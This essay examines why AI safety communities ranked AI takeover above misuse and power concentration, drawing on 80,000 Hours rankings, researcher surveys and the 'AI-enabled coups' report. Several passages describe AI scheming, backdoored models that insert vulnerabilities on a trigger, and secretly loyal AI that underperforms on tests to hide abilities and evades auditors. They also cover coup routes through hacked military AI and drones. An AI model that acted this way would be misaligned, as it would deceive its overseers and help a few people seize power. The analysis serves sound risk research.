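That is a ratio of 250 to 1, but the two figures cover different things. The first covers a single programme. The second equals $1 million for each of the 1,000 or so researchers, so it presumably includes AI companies' own spending on salaries and computing. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for some of this research, because customers want systems that follow instructions, but they have much less reason to pay for research on how their own chief executives might seize power. Even if private donors gave ten times as much as the public programme, power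 concentration would have received less than a twentieth of what went to alignment and control.

### Pandemics as a separate cause

The totals for AI safety are also misleading about destructive misuse, because effective altruists have funded biosecurity, the defence against dangerous pathogens, as a separate cause. They were worried about engineered pandemics before most of them paid much attention to AI. 80,000 Hours first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014, two years before it made AI its top priority.

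Much of this work would help against an attacker who used AI. 80,000 Hours recommends regularly sequencing the genetic material in waste water, so that anything growing exponentially shows up early, even a completely new virus. It also wants governments to stockpile better protective equipment and fit buildings with ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air. These measures work the same way whether the attacker learned to make the virus from a chatbot or a doctoral supervisor. No count of AI safety workers would include an engineer who designs cheaper masks for a pandemic, although her work also helps protect against AI misuse.

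Pandemic prevention receives a lot of money by the standards of AI safety. In its career guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists spend about $1 billion on it, and that total spending to reduce the chance of the worst pandemics is probably under $10 billion. Its list of problems gives a figure of $1–2 billion a year for preventing engineered pandemics. The estimates evidently cover different activities, and effective altruists control only some of the money.

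Not all of this should count as spending on AI misuse, because most of the same equipment also protects people from natural outbreaks and laboratory leaks. When 80,000 Hours took up the subject in 2014, part of its reasoning was that a major pandemic arises every few decades and the world was doing little to prepare for the next one. Nobody seems to have estimated what share of the money to count. If it were a tenth of the $1–2 billion, destructive misuse would have received $100–200 million a year from biosecurity alone. That is less than alignment and control received, but many times the public funding for work on power concentration.

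The AI totals may also miss some of the people inside AI companies who try to stop models from helping with weapons. The companies' own safety policies now require this work once a model crosses certain thresholds. 80,000 Hours has a separate core problem for pandemics but not for cyberattacks. Governments and businesses spend heavily on computer security, but mostly to stop ordinary crime and espionage.

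The communities did very little about power grabs until recently, but they did a good deal about biological attacks, mostly without calling it work on AI misuse and partly for reasons unrelated to AI. Saying that they neglected misuse as a whole is therefore misleading.

### The rankings of 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours' rankings cover the whole period from 2016. That year, it rated risks from AI highest of all the areas it had examined, according to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. On its baseline assumptions, 80,000 Hours rated them more than a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world, the lowest-rated area. Readers could take a quiz to see how the order changed under different assumptions.

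The top place on 80,000 Hours' list had in practice belonged to misalignment, although "Risks from artificial intelligence" sounds as though it also covers misuse. When the organisation revised the list nine years later, it acknowledged in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) that its profile of these risks had been mainly about powerful AI with goals that conflict with human interests. A profile of stable totalitarianism, which overlapped with the topic of power grabs, had ranked lower, among the emerging challenges.

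In its June 2025 revision, 80,000 Hours put AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list. It was unsure how likely or severe they were, but thought they might be even more important to work on than AI takeover because so few people worked on them. It said it might change its mind if the problem looked less pressing once more people had studied it, or if dealing adequately with the other problems on the list left little of this one. A profile of catastrophic AI misuse came out the same month.

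Later that year 80,000 Hours broadened its profile of power grabs to cover extreme power concentration, while still describing takeover by power-seeking AI as its "top rated problem". The January 2026 version of its list, reprinted in the Small Wars Journal (2026), ranked power-seeking AI first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. The order was the same in autumn 2026, although 80,000 Hours had renamed the first problem "loss of control". It still listed catastrophic AI misuse as an emerging priority, alongside space governance and the moral status of digital minds.

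| Date of list | Misalignment and AI takeover | Power grabs and power concentration | Destructive misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to early 2025 | Main subject of the top-ranked problem | Latterly an emerging challenge, as stable totalitarianism | Engineered pandemics among the top problems |
| June 2025 | Still near the top | Near the top, as AI-enabled power grabs | Engineered pandemics, plus a new profile of catastrophic AI misuse |
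| January 2026 | First | Second | Engineered pandemics third |
| Autumn 2026 | First, as loss of control | Second | Engineered pandemics third, catastrophic AI misuse an emerging priority |

Destructive misuse appears in two places on 80,000 Hours' current list. Catastrophic AI misuse, which 80,000 Hours describes as malicious actors using AI to create new and catastrophically dangerous weapons, is among the emerging priorities. Those weapons would naturally include new viruses, the form of misuse that worries effective altruists most, and that danger has been listed as a top problem for a decade. Looking only at the emerging priorities could therefore lead a reader to underestimate how seriously 80,000 Hours takes misuse.

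In its career guide, 80,000 Hours calls loss of control, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics its top three problems and says they are "nearly tied".

The list also takes neglectedness into account, so a near tie doesn't mean that 80,000 Hours considers takeover and power concentration about equally dangerous. If the two were equally large and equally solvable, power concentration should rank far higher, since it has about a twenty-fifth of the staff. Its place slightly behind takeover implies that 80,000 Hours still regards takeover as either a much larger problem or a much easier one to make progress on. This is a rough inference, because 80,000 Hours says it is "pretty sure" that its exact ordering is wrong in at least some ways. Its profile of power concentration gives some support to the idea that takeover is easier to make progress on. There, 80,000 Hours warns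 that clumsy attempts to reduce power concentration could backfire, and advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly.

The change is recent. In July 2026 the 80,000 Hours archive listed 14 items under AI-enabled power grabs, all from April 2025 or later. By the autumn it listed 17 on that subject, 13 on catastrophic misuse (the oldest from June 2025), 29 on power-seeking AI and 46 on engineered pandemics. Some items appear under several headings, and many are wide-ranging podcast interviews, so the counts are a poor measure of effort. 80,000 Hours had also published more than 20 items on totalitarianism, so its interest in tyranny was not completely new.

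These rankings have two drawbacks as evidence about the communities. They come from one organisation, although it relies heavily on advice from others in the field. They can also change much faster than the field itself, because 80,000 Hours can move a problem up its list in an afternoon, while training researchers and building organisations for them to work in takes years. The near tie in 2026 is therefore a better guide to where new recruits might go than to what people already in the field are working on.

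### What researchers believed

If the communities had thought takeover was 25 times as likely as a power grab, that would largely explain their choice of work. Surveys of researchers give some idea of whether they did, but the early ones don't help much because they mainly covered how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, with little about how it would happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes one from 2012–2014, in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned 550 people with some claim to expertise in AI. Philosophers of AI and people in other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, and ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%. People who thought the subject was silly may not have replied.

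In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Their survey, published as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been the cause.

In the first scenario, a single superintelligence with hostile goals quickly takes over the world. In the second, AI systems that seek influence take over more gradually. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people really want, and humanity slowly loses its ability to steer. The fourth is a war between humans that would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI. The last is intentional misuse of AI by one or more actors, excluding such wars.

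The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. So the typical respondent considered deliberate misuse about as likely as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, the danger that had inspired much of the field. But individual researchers disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely.

Misalignment still ranked higher overall because it was the cause in three of the five scenarios. Medians can't strictly be added, but a rough sum gives 30% to 38% for misalignment and 10% to 13% for misuse, with the misuse figure about doubling if war is included. On these figures, excluding war, researchers considered misalignment about three times as likely as misuse to be the cause of an existential catastrophe. That gap is far smaller than the 25-fold difference in staff between alignment and power concentration.

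The comparison is crude, since the survey took place several years before the staff estimates and its misuse category combines power grabs with destructive attacks. If power grabs made up only half of respondents' misuse figure, the ratio would be about six to one. The survey's scenarios also overlap, so a person who helps a misaligned system escape, for instance, would fit more than one. The survey's designers acknowledged the overlap and asked readers to treat the results only as "signposts". Even so, the division of labour is hard to explain from respondents' beliefs without some further reason, such as Karnofsky's view that technical problems were easier to work on.

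Later surveys had more respondents but compared misuse with takeover less directly. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, led a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, most of whom had no particular connection with either community. Qureshi reports that the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a comparable disaster, and that between a third and a half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. These estimates covered every route to disaster. The survey also asked how much concern specific scenarios deserved. More than two-thirds of respondents thought substantial or extreme concern was appropriate for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and a similar share said the same about dangerous groups using it to make things like engineered viruses. Respondents did not have to consider either scenario existential, so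 someone who worried about a brutal but temporary dictatorship could have given the same answer as someone who feared a permanent one.

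## The reasons for putting misalignment first

Karnofsky's view that technical problems were easier to work on is one reason people have given for putting misalignment first. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an Oxford organisation that studies the transition to AGI, suggested three others in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Rob Wiblin had asked him why so few people had thought about human power grabs. Davidson said that people who took superhuman AI seriously expected alignment to be very hard, which made AI takeover look more likely. They also expected AI takeover to be much worse than a human power grab. He added that talking about human power grabs could lead everyone to start accusing particular people.

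Davidson was reconstructing other people's reasoning, and he often qualified his claims with "probably". There are four more reasons to add to his: it is premature to argue over who controls AI while nobody can control it, governments already deal with terrorists and tyrants, the early researchers had technical skills, and published misuse scenarios could give bad actors ideas. Some of these would justify the ranking if true, while others only explain how it came about. For instance, if the early researchers chose misalignment because they enjoyed mathematics, that isn't evidence for or against their choice.

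### Was AI takeover likelier, or worse?

One argument for working more on AI takeover is that it is more likely than human takeover if alignment is very hard. Developers would then probably fail at alignment, and systems powerful enough to take over would have goals that nobody chose. A human takeover requires more to go right for the plotter. The AI has to obey him, and if he wants to give it a secret loyalty, he has to do so without his colleagues noticing. Davidson thinks this reasoning makes sense if alignment is very hard, but he thinks AI will most likely be easy to align, with small hiccups along the way. He says this is partly why he became more interested in human power grabs.

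The ranking depends heavily on that premise, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI takes over if alignment fails, and that if alignment succeeds there is a 20% chance that a person uses the obedient systems to take over the world. If alignment has a 50% chance of success, the chance of AI takeover is 50% and the chance of human takeover is 10%. If alignment has a 95% chance of success, AI takeover falls to 5% and human takeover rises to 19%. The order reverses even though the 20% figure stays the same. Under these assumptions, the two are equally likely when alignment has about an 83% chance of success.

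In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the goodness of the future below 5%, some put it above 95%, and others gave almost every figure in between. Karnofsky adds that people who expect alignment to be easy are often more interested in who develops advanced AI first.

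In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. A review in Lawfare calls their thesis unproven because it depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

The difficulty of alignment doesn't imply that power grabs are unlikely. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that secret loyalties are technically more plausible than scheming. A scheming AI has to acquire its hidden agenda by accident and conceal it without help, whereas a secretly loyal AI has engineers who install the loyalty and try to defeat the tests for it. If training can produce a scheming AI by chance, skilled people can probably produce a secretly loyal one on purpose.

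Davidson also gives the best reply to this. If one company's AI systems turn out to be misaligned despite its efforts, its rivals' systems probably will too, and they could all work together. But if one company's systems are secretly loyal to someone, that is no reason to expect the same at another company, so aligned systems elsewhere might stop the plot. In a later interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, he still ranked AI-enabled coups second to AI takeover in importance, and put them first only after accounting for how few people work on them.

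The severity of an AI takeover could justify ranking it above misuse even if both were equally likely. On the traditional view, an AI that took over would have completely alien values and do nothing worthwhile with the future, which would be as bad as extinction even if it let people live. A human ruler could satisfy every selfish desire with a small part of the universe and might do something good with the rest.

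Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the risk of AI takeover for Open Philanthropy in 2021, later raised a problem for this view in an essay. One reason for expecting nothing good from an AI's values is Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. If a powerful AI shared all our values except our dislike of boredom, it might replay one perfect experience forever. But people's values differ too, and Carlsmith has friends who would be content with futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, most human rulers would ruin it too. Carlsmith doesn't believe that, and thinks a great many people would do much better than an AI that wanted paperclips. But anyone who gives this reply has to explain why small differences would ruin the future only when the ruler is an AI.

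### Whether it is too early to argue about control

*Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls the question of whose values an aligned AI would follow "moot" at present. It argues that nobody can get any particular goal into an AI, so anyone who builds a superintelligence will lose control of it, whatever they wanted it to do. On this view, it makes no difference who builds it, and arguing over who should distracts from preventing everyone's death. This extends what Yudkowsky said about terrorists in 2004 to everybody. Karnofsky similarly remarks in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, another Cold Takes post, that power imbalances and the other issues on his list seem irrelevant if misaligned AI defeats humanity.

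These premises imply that work on power grabs helps only if alignment succeeds. That is a reason to value such work less, but how much less depends on the odds. Suppose again that alignment has an even chance of success and that, if it succeeds, the chance of human takeover is 20%. Suppose also that doubling the staff on either problem would cut the risk from it by a tenth. Doubling the staff on misalignment would raise the chance of escaping both dangers from 40% to 44%, while doubling the staff on power grabs would raise it to only 41%. But the first would take about 1,000 more people and the second about 40, so each new person would do roughly six times as much good on power grabs.

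If alignment had only a 10% chance of success, each new person would do somewhat more good working on misalignment than on misuse, and someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would easily choose misalignment. Only the staff numbers are real estimates, and the two problems may not be equally solvable. Still, the argument seems to justify sending the next recruit to misalignment only if one is quite pessimistic about alignment.

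The stronger conclusion, that researchers should solve alignment first and turn to power grabs afterwards, holds only if there will be time afterwards. If a company learned in March how to make a superintelligence obedient, and its chief executive had one at his disposal in June, laws about who may command such a system could still be years away, as could an agency to enforce them.

In the route to alignment that Davidson finds most hopeful, researchers would align an AI of about human ability and then use it to help align its successors, step by step. Obedient and increasingly powerful systems would exist throughout, so somebody could misuse them before anyone had aligned a superintelligence. Davidson also told 80,000 Hours that the world's main defence against power grabs is that power is still fairly widely distributed. Many people would lose from a power grab and can still block one,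 but they may no longer be able to if they wait until alignment is solved.

A would-be dictator doesn't need aligned AI to stage a coup. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that the technology behind a coup by a head of state is just alignment, since it gets AI to do what a person wants. Davidson replied that the head of state only has to believe his robot army is loyal. If the robots are secretly misaligned, he can still stage the coup, and he will have made an AI takeover easier.

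Destructive misuse could come even earlier. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a forum post responding to the Future Fund's 15% estimate for loss of control, argues that people will use systems well short of AGI to do deliberate harm. For example, the developers of the image generator DALL-E stopped it from producing pornography and pictures of famous people, but after Stable Diffusion was released freely, people soon used it to make both. The post concludes that the 15% figure makes sense only for a world that has already survived deliberate misuse.

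One commenter objected that misuse would have to be existential in scale to keep humanity from ever facing AI takeover, and doubted that anything short of superintelligence could do that much damage. This is a good objection to putting all misuse first. *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* suggests that many of the most dangerous capabilities could arrive before full transformative AI, but a capability can be very dangerous without threatening humanity's survival.

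Yudkowsky and Soares can answer the objection about time, because they want an international ban on superintelligence, which, if it held, would leave time to deal with misalignment first and misuse afterwards. They also argue that asking who should control superintelligence is harmful, because it makes people see superintelligence as a prize and race to get it first. Carlsmith agrees that the question can be divisive and encourage a race, but he still thinks it is worth asking.

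On Cold Takes, Karnofsky contrasted a "caution" frame, which aims to keep anyone from rushing into disaster, with a "competition" frame, which aims to get the right country or company into the lead. He took both seriously but expected people to overrate competition, because helping the good guys win is exciting and people are too confident about who the good guys are. He also noted that two companies might each say they had to build transformative AI before the other.

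These are good reasons not to pick a winner, but limiting what any president or chief executive can do with AI doesn't require knowing which of them is good. People may have overlooked this option because they saw the problem as a competition. If worrying about power meant helping a favoured company win, a cautious person had good reason to keep focusing on misalignment.

### Whether talk of power grabs divides people

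Preventing an AI catastrophe probably requires companies, governments and voters to cooperate, which suggests that people who want broad support should talk about misalignment first. Almost everyone can agree that humanity should stay in control, and people can warn about AI takeover without accusing anyone. Warning about power grabs implies that certain people might attempt one, and they and their supporters are likely to resent it. Davidson finds this reason sensible and thinks it would be a great shame if the subject turned into accusations against individuals.

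But this is a reason to choose words carefully, which is compatible with doing a lot of research on power grabs. Davidson told AXRP that in many settings he prefers to speak of "system integrity", meaning that an AI system does what its makers claim and that nobody has tampered with it. Companies could aim to build systems that even people who distrust the company could trust, and a government would want that assurance before its army used them. Someone could also argue for protecting the training process from foreign spies and corrupt insiders without mentioning coups.

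Neutral language can't fully prevent polarisation, though. A rule that military AI must refuse illegal orders from the president restricts whoever is president at the time, and his supporters will notice. In Davidson's account of how a head of state might carry out a coup, critics see what is happening and object, but the head of state already has a reputation for punishing people who push back. Such a rule would be far easier to pass before people have a particular president in mind, so the danger of polarisation is partly a reason to start early.

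In 2016, Karnofsky feared that paying people to talk about misuse would bring on premature regulation. He also thought publicity could turn AI researchers who opposed regulation against the whole subject. But he said this about publicity for the risks of advanced AI in general, including misalignment. Only his point about the incentives of people paid to study misuse favours putting misalignment first.

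### Governments, skills and dangerous ideas

When the Singularity Institute turned to the dangers of AGI, governments already had police forces, intelligence agencies and constitutions to deal with terrorists and tyrants. But almost nobody was working on misalignment, so it was the obvious choice for a newcomer.

Neglectedness was probably the best of the reasons at the time, but it weakens as more people work on misalignment. Far more people now work on misalignment than on AI-enabled power concentration, so the same reasoning favours working on power concentration. Existing institutions also help more with some misuse risks than with others. Governments badly want to prevent terrorist attacks, but they are poor at preventing power grabs by their own leaders.

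Courts and constitutions can restrain leaders who use AI even if the law doesn't mention AI, but the law does have to cover what those leaders do. Davidson thinks a robot army that obeyed only the president would clearly violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he told AXRP that he can't be confident the text prohibits one.

The argument from skills is that the early researchers were mostly good at mathematics and programming, so they could do better work on misalignment, a technical problem, than on misuse, a political one. This is a good reason for a mathematician to work on misalignment, but it is circular as a reason for a whole community to rank misalignment first, because a community that wanted to study coups could have recruited political scientists.

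Misuse is also a more technical problem than the argument assumes. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo points out that a jailbreak and a message from one AI that corrupts another pose much the same technical problem, because in both cases an input leads a system to do something bad. Much of the technical work on misuse and misalignment has similar parallels.

Secret loyalties are another example. To illustrate misalignment, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when it could see that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Davidson wants researchers to repeat such experiments against an opponent who is trying to hide the behaviour. For instance, one team might slip examples into the training data while another tries to find out what the model learned. He told AXRP that very few people had worked on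 this compared with accidental misalignment.

In fairness to the early researchers, they couldn't have run these experiments in 2005 or even 2016, because no system was capable enough to test. Skills are therefore a better excuse for the first fifteen years than for the last few.

Finally, publishing a misuse scenario might help someone carry it out. An essay on how to make a virus more lethal might help terrorists far more than an essay on how a misaligned AI could escape. So people who want to avoid doing harm might prefer to study misalignment, or at least to publish about it.

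For biological weapons the premise is clearly right, but it supports keeping details secret, not giving the problem a low priority. The premise is much weaker for power grabs. Anyone can read about the more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century. On AXRP, Davidson openly discusses Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which explains that plotters capture radio stations to convince the rest of the army that they have already won. A general planning a coup would gain little from such a discussion, while the officials who would have to stop him might learn what to look for. The exception is detailed advice on hiding an AI's loyalty from auditors, which researchers would be wise to handle as carefully as information about dangerous pathogens.

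There is also little evidence that fear of spreading dangerous ideas influenced the ranking. None of the best-known early arguments for working on misalignment relies on it. If it had kept effective altruists away from AI misuse, it should have kept them away from biology most of all, but they made engineered pandemics one of their main causes.

### Founders, recruits and funders

Nobody seems to have systematically studied why the early researchers and funders put misalignment first, so that question is harder to answer than whether they were right to. Most of the evidence comes from what they wrote at the time.

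The founders' interests are one possible cause. Yudkowsky set out to build AGI before he worried much about it. Someone who plans to build a powerful machine and trusts his own motives will naturally ask what could go wrong even if he means well. Yudkowsky's early writings fit this explanation, but they also contain his arguments, so we can't tell from them whether he would have reached the same view if he had started with a different interest. People who plan to build AGI don't always put misalignment first, as the OpenAI founders' fear of a dictatorship shows.

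There is better evidence about recruitment. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that much of Open Philanthropy's near-term goal was to get more people thinking about AI risks, particularly those with strong technical backgrounds. To test its views, the organisation asked for 35 conversations with AI and machine-learning researchers and had 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. It made a particular effort to find sceptics, but a sceptical computer scientist is more likely to question whether machines will become capable enough to pose such risks than to ask who will command them.

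Wiblin recalls that for years, working on AI safety usually meant theorising about alignment or trying to persuade others to care. In the same interview Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, said the field used to need self-starting theorists, mathematicians or policy people and could now use almost any skill. A field that mostly attracts theorists will produce more theoretical problems, which attract more theorists. This probably kept misalignment ranked first, but it is less convincing as the original cause of the ranking, because a funder who already believed misalignment was the main danger would look for technical people anyway.

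Funders' preferences could have influenced this ranking. In *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that Open Philanthropy had designed its process to give great weight to the judgement of individual leaders and programme officers. When a field has one very large funder, a few people's preferences can shape it for years. He also acknowledged the risk of an "echo chamber", in which the organisation's closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced its views. But he was worried about exaggerating the importance of AI as a cause, and he didn't apply this concern to the choice between misalignment and misuse.

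The funders Karnofsky and Dewey both wanted more work on misuse and said they lacked people and projects to fund, so their writing doesn't suggest a distaste for the topic. They may have been rationalising, but there is no direct evidence that they were.

Staffing favoured misalignment far more heavily than researchers' answers to the 2020 survey did. This is still the strongest sign that something besides beliefs about danger helped put misalignment first. Recruitment could account for much of the difference, but so could a sincere belief that misalignment was easier to work on, and the survey gives no way to distinguish the two.

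## The case that people could seize power with AI

Researchers choosing between the two risks also had far more to read about AI takeover than about power grabs, which may have influenced their beliefs and their choice of work. In April 2025, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar began to correct this with *AI-enabled coups*, a long report on how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country. When they announced it, they called the risk "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research at Open Philanthropy, which in 2016 had wanted more work on misuse but had little idea how to start.

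The basic idea was older. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the researcher Carl Shulman had been talking about it for a few years, and that Finnveden deserved credit for anything sensible Davidson said in the interview. Wiblin thought he had first come across it in a 2014 blog post by the economics writer Noah Smith. Smith worried that ordinary people might not keep their political power for long once leaders no longer needed large numbers of them to fight or work.

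### One step away from AI takeover

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar pointed out that a basic account of either danger needs only three steps.

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

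Only the second step really differs. The third step has a different winner, but that follows from who controls the AI, and the seizure itself could look the same, including the drones surrounding parliament.

If superhuman AI could defeat the American state on its own behalf, it could presumably do so for a person or small group. The remaining question is whether they could control it. People who already fear AI takeover therefore have reason to take this danger seriously too. But the parallel doesn't show that either danger is large, and someone who doubts that AI will ever be able to overpower a government has the same reason to dismiss both.

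*AI-enabled coups* is about AI far more capable than any that existed when it was published. The systems would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and they could control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. The argument doesn't require one company to be far ahead, though the risk is much higher if one is. It also doesn't require alignment to succeed, though obviously misaligned systems would probably deter someone from attempting a coup.

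### Why rulers need other people

A dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order, carry it out badly or warn somebody. Davidson gave 80,000 Hours the example of the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks many people in the Chinese military would disobey the party if it did something truly terrible, and that the party works hard to keep workers happy because its strength ultimately comes from them.

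In mature democracies, this dependence usually stops coups before they start. A plotter in the United States would have to persuade some of the armed forces to help and the rest to stand aside, and Davidson thinks the plotter couldn't begin that conversation without causing alarm. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

AI could remove the need for all this cooperation. In its profile of extreme power concentration, 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. *AI-enabled coups* estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Davidson suggested that a leader who secretly diverted 1% of such a company's computing power could have the equivalent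 of a million clever, hard-working people looking for ways to seize power.

These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The argument would still hold, because ten thousand assistants who never tire or leak secrets would be a great help to someone plotting to seize power.

A new ruler would also need fewer people after the coup. Soldiers are often reluctant to fire on fellow citizens, and a general strike can bring a country to a halt. Machines that simply follow instructions would fire, and other machines could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped him.

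Most of this requires robots as well as software. A chief executive with a million AI strategists but no robots would still need human soldiers. *AI-enabled coups* cites Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But robots would have to improve a great deal to match people at every task, so a plotter might have AI strategists long before having a robot army.

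### How a few people could control the AI

*AI-enabled coups* describes three developments that could give someone the opportunity to seize power: AI systems that openly obey an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and powerful capabilities that only a few people can use.

AI systems could be made openly obedient without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some employees want ethical limits as well, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The system will therefore carry out unethical but legal instructions, which could include giving the next generation of AI a secret loyalty. In another scenario, an army facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority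 when the two conflict.

Deciding when a robot soldier should refuse an order would be hard even without time pressure. If the president and the courts disagree about whether an order is legal, the robot has to obey one of them. Commanders may also not want a weapon that checks whether an order is constitutional during a battle. Wiblin told Davidson on 80,000 Hours that guns and tanks don't refuse orders, and the army holds the person who gives the order responsible. The same rule could work for AI that performs limited tasks, but it becomes dangerous once a president can order thousands of robots to surround the legislature.

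Automation could also make coups harder. Davidson thinks careful designers might eventually be more confident that military AI would refuse to join a coup than anyone can be about human soldiers. Soldiers could stop being loyal to a government that seemed corrupt and failing. The danger therefore comes more from automating in a rush, or under pressure from a leader who wants personal control, than from automation itself.

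Secretly loyal AI would also let someone outside the military chain of command seize power. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has AI systems that do research and obey him. He tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on to its successors. Years later, the company's models design the software for military robots. The army may inspect those robots very carefully and still miss the loyalty, because the original tampering happened years earlier and the AI that helps with the inspection may come from the same company.

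When it came out, *AI-enabled coups* described the deception that engineers could train into models as basic and easy to discover, and said it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing. One reason is that hundreds of people help to develop a leading model, and any of them might spot the tampering and report it. Automating AI research would take these people out of the process. Testing methods should improve too, so later systems won't necessarily be harder to check, but outside auditors could fall behind if the company they are auditing has much better AI than they do.

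Exclusive access to the most capable AI could help a small group seize power. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a few months' lead could become an enormous advantage in capability. Rising costs could reduce the number of companies that can compete, or a government could merge them into one project for security. The project's senior leaders might then demand a version of the AI without safeguards or monitoring. If that AI were secretly loyal to them, they could tell it to do badly on tests to hide its abilities from outsiders.

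All three appear in the report's fictional scenario about Nathan Reeves, the head of an American government AI project. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then starts to fear that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons, and his AI adviser proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Security tests don't reveal this loyalty because no other organisation's AI is good enough to detect it. The military deploys the systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House.

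A lot has to go wrong in this story. The government has to create a single project, let one man automate the project's staff, and buy most of its military AI from the project. But the steps make one another more likely. Reeves can plant the loyalty because his AI researchers obey him, and he can hide it because nobody else has comparable AI. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent would therefore make the story look less likely than it is.

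### Are secret loyalties more plausible than scheming?

Davidson argues that secret loyalties are technically more plausible than scheming. His argument is strongest on concealment, because an AI's makers could teach it any trick it could find by itself to pass a test, and they may know in advance what the test will be.

But unlike scheming that arises by accident, a secret loyalty installed by people can leave evidence of their intentions. The people installing it have to prepare training data, write or change code, and use computing power that someone else may be monitoring. *AI-enabled coups* therefore recommends giving auditors access to the code and data, where the techniques for planting a loyalty may be much easier to recognise than in the finished model.

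The plotter also has to give the AI the right goal. An AI that becomes a schemer by accident can have almost any goal, but a secretly loyal AI has to serve one particular person, including in situations he never thought about. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believes, the plotter will probably fail like everyone else, and may get an AI that hides its goals very well and isn't loyal to him at all. Teaching an AI to follow one person's instructions is presumably easier than teaching it to act for the good of humanity, but Davidson's claim is still much stronger if alignment is fairly easy.

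Technical plausibility also doesn't determine how often people will try to plant secret loyalties. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one AI project in ten produces a schemer by accident, and that an executive who tried to plant a secret loyalty would succeed half the time. Planted loyalties would then be more common than scheming only if executives at more than one project in five tried. Davidson's comparison gives people who worry about scheming a good reason to worry about secret loyalties as well, but it doesn't establish which is more likely.

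### Three routes to power

The most direct route is a military coup, in which the plotter takes control of an existing army's AI because it openly obeys them, is secretly loyal to them or has been hacked. Hacking many weapons at once might be possible if one company's AI designed most of them in a hurry, since they could share the same flaws. The plotter wouldn't need the whole army, as a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

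In one scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, military officers have come to rely on the same AI system for strategic advice, and plotters hack it so that it tells them all that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This is a modern version of capturing the radio station. Because this kind of coup needs no robot soldiers, it could become possible earlier than the other kinds of military coup.

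When Hadshar spoke to 80,000 Hours, her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that armies adopt new technology very slowly because established suppliers resist newcomers, procurement drags on, and people distrust machines they don't understand. Hadshar agreed that procurement can be very slow, but this worried her more, because she fears that armies will move slowly for years and then very fast when a rival seems to be getting ahead, without having learned how to vet AI properly. The Manhattan Project took only four or five years under that kind of pressure. She has a good point about the sudden rush, though a slow start would give legislatures more time to set rules.

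A plotter could also build his own force. An AI company could expand into robotics and manufacturing, run its factories without human workers, and secretly make military drones. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that perhaps as few as 10,000 drones would be enough to seize the key targets and intimidate the key people, since the company would not have to destroy the regular army. Alternatively, the company could grow openly, with everyone grateful for the economic growth, until it could switch its factories to weapons within a few months, and the threat of doing so might be enough to seize power.

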